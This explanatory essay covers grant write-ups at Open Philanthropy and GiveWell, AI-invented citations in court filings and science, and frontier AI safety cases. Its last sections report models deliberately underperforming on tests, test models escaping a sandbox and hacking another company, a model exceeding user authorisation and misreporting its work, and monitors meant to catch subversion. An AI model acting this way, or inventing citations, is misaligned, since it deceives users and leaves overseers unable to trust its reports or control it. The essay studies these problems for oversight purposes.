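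The staff time costs little compared with a large grant. At $150 an hour (an invented figure), 70 hours cost $10,500, less than 0.1% of a $14 million grant. Writing the explanation would be worth the cost if it made the grant even 0.1% more effective. But staff could have spent those hours finding another good grant, and the calculation leaves out any harm to grantees or to the funder's reputation.

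### How short the explanations became

Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and their public write-ups averaged 2.5 paragraphs. For 23 of the 30, the main text was a single paragraph, so the other seven averaged about seven paragraphs. Paragraphs are a crude measure, but one paragraph can't contain much of the case for spending $14 million.

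Grilo wanted longer explanations. One commenter predicted that somebody would find factual errors in a published analysis, others would call the work shoddy, and a later article would cite it as proof of incompetent leadership. The commenter thought that removing the errors beforehand would take more effort than it was worth. Others replied that people trust GiveWell despite the criticism its detailed spreadsheets attract, or even because it publishes them. Another reply was that a funder could publish a few paragraphs without releasing its whole analysis. An error in a short summary would be more likely to matter, since the summary would contain the main reasons.

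A member of Open Philanthropy's staff said that few people would read longer write-ups and that most of those who did could not redirect much money. Grilo suggested publishing grantees' applications instead, which would take little extra work. Open Philanthropy had already tried this, and applicants left things out or had to write a second version for the public. The meat industry also used *The Guardian*'s application for funding to cover factory farming as evidence that the newspaper was biased.

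A commenter on Grilo's article suggested that funds making many modest grants could save work by choosing about 10% of them at random, after making their decisions, and explaining only those in detail. Grilo guessed that this would provide more than half the value of explaining them all. The idea seems good for larger funders too. Staff would not know in advance which grants they would have to explain, giving them a reason to keep decent records on every one. The funder would still need to exempt sensitive grants, and could abuse the exemption to hide weak ones.

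### Records for colleagues and records for the public

Open Philanthropy kept writing down its reasons, but it began to write its recommendations to colleagues and its public explanations separately. Before the change, grantmakers wrote one document that served both purposes, so publishing took only some extra work on a document the organisation needed anyway. The split saved grantmakers time, but other staff then had to write every public explanation as an additional task.

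The internal documentation is still fairly demanding. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how an investigator usually sends senior staff a short write-up, investigates for one to three months, and then submits a more detailed case for approval. Under Open Philanthropy's *our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted the public text after approval and the investigator checked it, so writing that text could not have improved the decision.

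An internal record can be franker than a public one. An investigator can tell colleagues that a charity's director seems disorganised, which a sensible funder would not publish. But the investigator has often discussed the grant with those colleagues before starting the detailed research and probably knows what they think of it, which is one of the conditions Lerner and Tetlock found unhelpful. The public's views are harder to predict, but writing for the public can improve a decision only if staff do it before deciding.

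Outsiders also cannot tell a careful internal record from a careless one. Karnofsky kept open the option of sharing more with particular people who would respect confidentiality. AI developers similarly redact their public risk reports but show outside reviewers more.

The public record has since become less detailed. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the organization produced a page with a brief summary for most grants until mid-2025. It now lists the vast majority of grants in databases, leaving out rare cases where publicity could endanger a grantee or undermine its work. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, written for grantees, says that the website gives each grant's broad purpose and rationale by default. The organization wants its newsletter to be the "front page" for its general thinking. It has also committed $1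 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, so some of its largest grants should come with a full public explanation written by GiveWell.

### What GiveWell gets for its effort

GiveWell expects to publish a page on every grant it recommends, and aims to do so within three months of approval. In November 2025, it reported that 22 pages had missed the target, eight of them by more than three months. It had also left most of its reviews of possible programmes unpublished for years, because preparing them for publication took time that staff preferred to spend on new research.

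To speed things up, researchers must now write a first draft of the public page before they ask for a grant to be approved. This may also improve decisions, since in Liu's experiment with judges it mattered whether the reasons or the verdict came first. GiveWell says that writing up its research and getting feedback has occasionally changed its conclusions.

Written records also let new people re-examine old decisions. In 2023 about five staff spent two weeks on each of GiveWell's four top charities, looking for ways the research could be wrong. Most of them had little experience of the charities they examined, so they relied heavily on the written reports and had trouble where these were unclear. The exercise took about 40 weeks of staff time, plus help from colleagues and outside experts. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (GiveWell, 2024) reports that GiveWell does around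 50,000 hours of research a year, so the 40 weeks were roughly 3% of a year's work.

The team found weaknesses that a check of the footnotes would have missed. GiveWell had taken its figure for young children's malaria deaths in Chad in 2019, about 4,500, from a respected research institute. A United Nations estimate was about 11,000. The citation was accurate, but GiveWell had not compared the figure with other sources. After it did, it directed over $29 million in new funding to malaria programmes in Chad.

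GiveWell's assumption that only about 5% of people would get bed nets without a distribution campaign was also out of date. It was based on trials that were mostly from the 1990s or earlier. GiveWell's new estimate for young children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 28%. Corrections like this reduced the estimated cost-effectiveness of net campaigns by 20–25% but did not change any grants.

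GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that the exercise led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made in 2024 and prevented about $20 million in others, out of a total of roughly $340 million. These are GiveWell's own rough estimates of what it would have done otherwise, and nobody knows how many more lives the new grants will save. But they are unusually direct evidence that reviewing recorded reasoning can change decisions. Most of this benefit came from staff, who could have used an unpublished record. Publication helped outsiders contribute, and GiveWell later received feedback about possible publication bias in its vitamin A evidence, an issue the team had not flagged.

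Repeating such an exercise for every grant would be expensive, so GiveWell has tried using AI models to critique its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes tests in six areas, each of which took about 75 minutes of staff time. The AI produced 15 or more criticisms in each area, and researchers found two to four of them worth pursuing. Some of the others were based on a misunderstanding of the research or cited evidence that did not exist. In August 2026, GiveWell reported better results on a narrower task. GiveWell said that, with human oversight, its own AI tool could catch errors in cost-effectiveness models that staff previously had to find by tedious review.

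## Citations written by AI systems

When GiveWell asked AI models to criticise its research, some of the criticisms cited evidence that did not exist. People now use AI systems to write court filings, scientific papers and answers with citations. A model can add a link faster than a person can open it, so most of the work of citing is now checking the sources.

### How a model comes by its source

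Many AI search tools search the web first, then have a model write an answer from the pages they find. Because the pages exist, the typical error is a claim that the cited page doesn't fully support. The model may combine facts from two pages and link only one, or change a page's "may" to "does".

Other systems write the text first and then look for a source. As a result, they can link to pages that are on the right topic but had no influence on the answer and may not support it.

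A model can also produce a reference from memory, without searching. It has learned what references look like, so it can combine a plausible title with a real journal and well-known authors. Most fabricated citations seem to arise this way. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such errors in court documents, says legal citations are easy to fake because they always have the same format.

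Readers usually can't see how a model found a source, but a dead link can be a sign that the model invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. This method would wrongly include real pages that the archive had never saved. Across ten models, most of them released in 2025 or earlier, 3–13% of all cited addresses were apparently invented.

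For four of the OpenAI models, every dead link looked invented, which suggests that they sometimes wrote addresses without retrieving anything. Better retrieval would help with this. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent pointed to pages that had once existed, and a more up-to-date search index would help with those.

### Two measures of citation quality

Researchers usually score AI citations with two measures:

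- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their statement.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined citation recall and citation precision in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They expect a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". If no single citation supports a whole sentence but its citations together do, each one that supports part of the sentence counts towards precision.

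Suppose an AI system writes five sentences about an imaginary bridge.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Page A gives this date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It carries 40,000 cars and 200 trains a day | Page B gives the cars, page C the trains | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Engineers replaced its cables in 2015 | Page D describes an inspection in 2015; page E is about another bridge | No | 0 of 2 |
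| The work cost £12 million | No citation | No | None given |
| It is the oldest bridge in the county | Page F calls it the county's oldest steel bridge | No | 0 of 1 |

The citations fully support two of the five sentences, so recall is 40%. Three of the six citations count, so precision is 50%.

A developer could improve one score without making the answer more reliable. Deleting the links to pages D, E and F would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 40%. Linking dozens of pages to every sentence might raise recall but would sharply lower precision. Both measures also give every sentence equal weight, so an error in a central claim lowers the score no more than one in a passing remark.

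### From search engines to research agents

In early 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 queries each. Human judges found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected this was because some engines copied sentences from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

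Two audits in 2025 focused on news. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from articles and asking them to identify each article and its publisher. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

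The most recent large test, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), covers research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with links. It tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software extracted each claim and its link and opened the page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

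| Model | Links that opened | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who opened these links and glanced at the headlines would have found little wrong, because the problems appear only when someone looks for the specific claim on the page. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

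More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its tools only twice, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims. This fell to 46% with a limit of ten uses and to 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 58%. The researchers think models confuse facts from different sources as they collect more of them.

The scores may be too low. If a link came at the end of a passage, the software assigned it to every earlier sentence that had no link. If the link supported only the last sentence, the model would lose marks on the others. The judge also failed claims it was unsure about, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. These problems make the results hard to compare with the 17% error rate that auditors found in medical papers. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

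*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### What readers do with the links

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 303 people. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive answers with no citations, one or five. For some people, the citations were random links taken from other participants' questions.

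In one experiment, people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The relevant citations were links to the top search results for text the chatbot had already written, and the experiment did not test whether they supported that text.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them, and more than half of the participants who saw citations never checked one. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even fewer people probably read a source.

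People who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less. This doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. But when people had checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (an average of 7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). A glance at the link's address may have been enough to remove any trust added by an irrelevant citation.

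GiveWell can rely on occasional checks because many people read the same page, and one of them may find an error. A chatbot's answer often has only one reader. If that reader behaves like the participants in this experiment, they won't look at the sources for about nine in ten answers.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have to support their arguments with earlier decisions, and their opponents benefit from finding a bad citation. Courts are therefore one of the few places where someone regularly has a motive to check citations.

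Charlotin had listed an estimated 712 court decisions about AI-invented material by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* reports a total of 2,203 by October 2026. The list mostly covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and many entries record only a warning.

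*AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that did not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally puts the British share at 64%, although some of its 100 entries are only suspected cases. People without lawyers also find it hardest to check citations. They lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

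Among lawyers, the errors come mainly from small practices. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up much of the profession, so they may not be much more careless than large ones.

Commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still produced made-up information 17–33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

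### Who catches them, and what follows

An Illinois case shows how thoroughly a motivated opponent can check citations. The plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that one case in the defence's brief seemed to have been "invented out of thin-air". The lead defence lawyer replied that it was only one of 58 cases cited. The plaintiffs' lawyers then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief, and AI errors in two earlier filings.

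In December 2025 the court sanctioned the law firm $50,000 and the partner who had used ChatGPT $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had known colleagues would review the brief, and they did, but the lead lawyer didn't think a final review included checking the cases. As with the Nimrod safety case, several people signed off on evidence that none of them had read.

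In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never personally checked the citations. Looking up five at random would have had about a 75% chance of exposing at least one fake. After the lawyer filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against the client in February 2026. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the problem.

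Payments like this give opponents another reason to check citations, and courts can also penalise those who don't. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that a California appeal court refused to award money to lawyers who had failed to tell it about their opponent's fabricated citations.

Opposing lawyers still miss some errors in court filings. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges themselves found at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresentations of the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had raised them.

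When a court has to check citations itself, it has less time for other work. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026). The court had spent considerable time verifying her submissions, though it noted that even a "cursory" search of its database would have revealed many of the errors in them.

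A federal court in Mississippi also issued an order that cited a non-existent appeal decision and statements from fictitious people. The court admitted that a law clerk had used AI but called the errors "clerical", much as the White House had blamed "formatting issues". In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later order in the case and reassigned it to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

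Most penalties are much lighter. Among the 158 American lawyer entries with a dollar figure, Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries. Several judges have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem promptly.

It is hard to tell whether sanctions deter anyone. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But more lawyers may be using AI, and more opponents know to look for its mistakes. The share of AI-assisted filings with false citations could have fallen while the number of cases rose.

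### Invented references in science

Scientific papers contain far more invented references than courts have found in legal filings, and nobody has the motive to look for them that an opposing party has in court. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT. It estimated that the four collections it studied would contain about 147,000 invented references from 2025 alone.

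By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in a large archive of medical and biological papers were invented, as were an estimated 1.91% in a collection of social science preprints. Most affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones hard to spot. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five has a 10% chance of finding it.

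*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, reports a much lower count: 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice that number for a single month in their medical archive. Topaz's count may be lower partly because his team verified only references with an identification number, which an invented reference may lack. Zhao and colleagues' method can catch references without a number, but it only estimates a total and can't establish that any particular reference is fake.

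Both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

The usual safeguards catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of those submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. When biology preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85% of those references were still there. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, so even specialists in language models let them through. Conferences such as ICLR and ACL have since begun to reject papers for invented references.

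### Can AI check the links?

Simple software can already check whether a web page exists. Rao and colleagues wrote a free, 83-line tool that tests whether a link opens and searches for it in the Wayback Machine. They let three models use it to correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed its checks.

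The tool could not classify up to a fifth of the links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

Invented references to papers are harder to confirm, because a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented. One of the 30 had a real title and the correct conference, but every author listed was wrong.

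When invented references are rare, many of the warnings from a tool that detects them will be false. Suppose 3 of 1,000 references are invented, and a tool catches all three but also flags 1% of the real ones. It will produce about 13 warnings, ten of them false. A journal would be wrong to reject papers on those warnings alone, but looking up 13 references is far less work than looking up 1,000.

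Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, and a tool that only tests links could make matters worse. If a model replaces a dead link with a live one, the citation looks more convincing, but the new page may not support the sentence either. Lawyers in Oregon did something similar by hand when they deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill AI.

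AI can do some of this harder work if it reads the source. *Is this Citation on Point?* argues that tools could still save lawyers time by separating easy cases from those that need a person's judgement. Asking a chatbot to check its own text is much less useful. In the Louisiana case that The Straits Times describes, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them. The lawyer then filed the brief without reviewing it, and the judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations.

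A moderately accurate checker could still reduce the time needed to check a long report. Suppose the report has 200 links, 20 of them bad, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. If an AI checker catches 90% of the bad links and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, it will flag 36 links, which a person can check in three hours. (These accuracy figures are invented.) Two bad links would still get through, and either might support a claim that a decision depends on. If the decision depends on five links, a person can check all five in another 25 minutes, whether or not the AI flagged them.

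## Safety cases and disclosure rules for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have to assess risks much more serious than invented citations. They need to explain why a model won't help somebody attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and why it won't work against the company that built it. Since 2024, researchers, governments and several developers have tried to do this with safety cases, which they borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

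### The four parts of an AI safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that each safety case should have four parts. They illustrated these with an imaginary model that anyone could use online, but did not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real model.

| Part | What it settles | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | The chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million a year |
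| Arguments | Why the developer thinks the model meets the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | What supports the arguments | Test results with the scripts that produced them, advice from named experts, a report by outsiders who attacked the system |
| Scope | When the argument applies | Until users' methods improve by more than a year's expected progress, or the developer does substantial further training |

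The developer has to treat the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Officials did the opposite with the Nimrod aircraft, assuming it was "safe anyway".

Nobody can directly measure a risk of one in ten million a year, so the developer has to support that figure by reasoning from things that testers can measure. The arguments in a safety case therefore matter at least as much as the test results. In the scope of the case, the developer states in advance what would make the evidence out of date and require a new case.

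Several developers already had safety frameworks, company-wide policies that list dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model acquires them. A safety case covers a single system, but in it the developer also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays below its danger levels is safe to release. The manager's launch memo lacked this warrant.

After the developer writes the case, somebody else, preferably from outside the company, reviews it, and then a board or regulator decides. Buhl and colleagues warned that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to do these reviews well.

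### One argument from top to bottom

The simplest case for releasing a model is that it could not cause a particular harm even if it tried, which is called an inability argument. For example, a developer might argue that its new model cannot black out a city by hacking the electricity grid. The case might run as follows (the details are invented).

| Level | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk of a deadly blackout |
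| Main argument | The model cannot carry out such an attack, or guide an amateur through one |
| Why the test is relevant | Any such attack involves breaking into a network that is harder to enter than our practice network |
| Claim about ability | The model cannot break into the practice network |
| Test result | The model failed in all 50 attempts |

The step from the test result to the claim about ability needs the most scrutiny, because a model can fail by chance at a task it is able to do. A model that succeeds once in every 50 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A criminal who ran it 200 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

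Testers can count a task as passed if the model succeeds even once in several tries. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic once planned to allow ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. A model with that success rate would pass about 65% of the time with ten tries, compared with 10% of the time with one.

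The testers might also have given the model poor tools or instructions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier tests prompted models like chatbots answering a user's question. The same model may do far more when it can run programs and correct its mistakes. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* makes this criticism of Google DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous hacking abilities. The tests seemed good, but the testers had probably not drawn out the model's best performance, and the company didn't say what score would imply safety.

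Finally, the model might have underperformed on purpose. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise and could deliberately do worse on them, perhaps to improve their chances of release or to face less monitoring. If the model in the example did this, running the test another thousand times would not help.

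Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which started a research programme on AI safety cases in 2024, argues that a search that finds no danger counts as evidence only if the developer can show reason to think the search was reliable, for example because the people attacking the system were skilled and motivated. A developer could test these people by training a copy of the model to hide a skill, giving them the copy without warning, and seeing whether they find the skill.

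Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff treat the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods may reveal more capability. This is sensible, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. The developer therefore has to add a safety margin, for instance by testing the model on a practice network that is much easier to enter than a real one. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold only because staff couldn't rule out that it had.

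The argument is also weak at a higher level, because criminals might get into the grid by tricking an employee into revealing a password, in which case the practice network tested the wrong skill.

### What a safety test measures

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) makes a broader version of this point. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on tests somebody built, and "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The post is mainly about how models respond to risky requests rather than what they can do, but the warning applies to both.

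In one of its examples, a developer measures safety by how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. The test would measure refusal accurately but safety poorly, because a model that always refused would get a perfect score and still fail people who needed support or a helpline number.

Small choices in a test's design, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are ordered, can also change the result. A model that refuses a harmful request at first may give in by the fifth message, so a test with single questions would miss the problem. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the three steps that Anthropic thinks developers should take first: define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report statistical uncertainty.

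*Measuring what Matters* (Mahdi, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models with a team that included 29 expert reviewers. It found recurring faults in what the tests measured, the tasks they used and how they scored the answers, all of which weakened the conclusions drawn from them.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI tests as biologists read one another's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In one of her examples, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment stops cells from producing it, but the cells might instead be destroying it faster. A reader who asked the same questions about the practice network would conclude that the model had failed in 50 attempts with one set of tools, which is a much weaker claim than saying it cannot succeed.

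Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so such tests may be more reliable for comparing two models than for estimating how often either one will misbehave.

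### The objection from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. All three work at the University of York, where engineers developed Goal Structuring Notation.

Feakins and colleagues complain mainly about the timing of AI safety cases. In aviation, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of a project and update it until the last aircraft is retired. Most AI safety cases cover a finished model that the developer is about to release. Feakins and colleagues say an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. An inability argument is mostly based on testers having looked for a problem and found none.

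They also found steps missing from the arguments. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports it. The criticism is fair, though Goal Structuring Notation, which they use for their own example, also lets authors rest a claim directly on evidence. They warn that such cases could turn into "paper safety", documents that only confirm what a company has already decided.

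Their alternative is to start with a list of hazards and record how the developer dealt with each one at every stage. For biological weapons, the training data will contain some dangerous knowledge because it is too large for anyone to remove all of it. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further training and safeguards where that proves unreliable, and record the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk. The decision should also cover side effects, since training a model on people's approval can make it more likely to flatter them.

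This would produce a much better evidence trail than a case written in the last week before release. An investigator could see who knew about a danger and when, which was hard to establish for the Boeing 737 MAX. But aircraft engineers can calculate roughly how a thicker wing will behave, while AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a wing, and developers would still depend heavily on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many engineering calculations will be hard to apply to AI.

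They also object to a proposal that reviewers read an opposing "risk case" alongside the safety case, because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the ministry was considering them as a replacement for safety cases. A risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous, is close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and seems a useful defence against paper safety.

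### Doubts that anyone can write a strong case yet

Other critics think the shortage of evidence matters more than the format. When AISI began its programme, it said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. Every method for controlling such models depended on unsolved scientific problems, and researchers disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were. AISI chose to work on sketches instead. A sketch sets out the argument a developer might make if certain experiments turned out well, and it can at least show which experiments are worth running.

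According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases could make researchers' judgement worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This resembles Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Inability arguments are especially vulnerable to this bias because careless testing makes them look stronger. A team that gives the model poor tools and stops after ten attempts will see the model succeed less often than a team that works hard to get it to succeed.

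The shortage of evidence has become more serious as models have improved. In 2024, AISI could say that tests of ability were enough for some of the worst risks, because models weren't yet capable of causing them. But in the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A developer can hardly argue that models like these are unable to hack, so it has to argue that its safeguards will stop them or that they won't try. Both claims are harder to test than a claim about ability.

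### What developers have adopted

By 2024, two developers had written something like a safety case into their policies for future models. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for more dangerous systems, and Google DeepMind planned a safety case checked by a red team, a group assigned to attack the system. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic's current policy relies on regular risk reports, which the company aims to publish every three to six months.

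In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would address part of the objection about timing. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

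Some of the guidelines would improve the evidence itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should measure whether models recognise tests and decide in advance what level of recognition would block further progress. They should also log AI agents' actions in storage that nobody can later edit, so that investigators can trust the records. The guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use or release of a model.

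OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI said the new requirements were slowing its releases.

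There is some evidence that safety findings now change OpenAI's decisions. In late September the company decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it too often went beyond what users had authorised and didn't report its work accurately enough. But OpenAI announced this at about the same time as it published the safety case guidelines, so the guidelines probably contributed little to the decision, and ordinary tests with a firm standard may have been enough.

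### Outsiders inside the company

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments complement its safety cases and gives the four claims that Apollo will assess:

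- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

None of these is an inability claim. Two of them depend on the last, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving any sign, clean tests and a clean record inside the company would be much weaker evidence. Apollo's readers should therefore look first at how it tested the monitors.

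Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the arrangement because OpenAI can often approve the assessment teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-like access.

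Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know where evidence is missing, even if they can't see what it is.

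### What the law makes developers show

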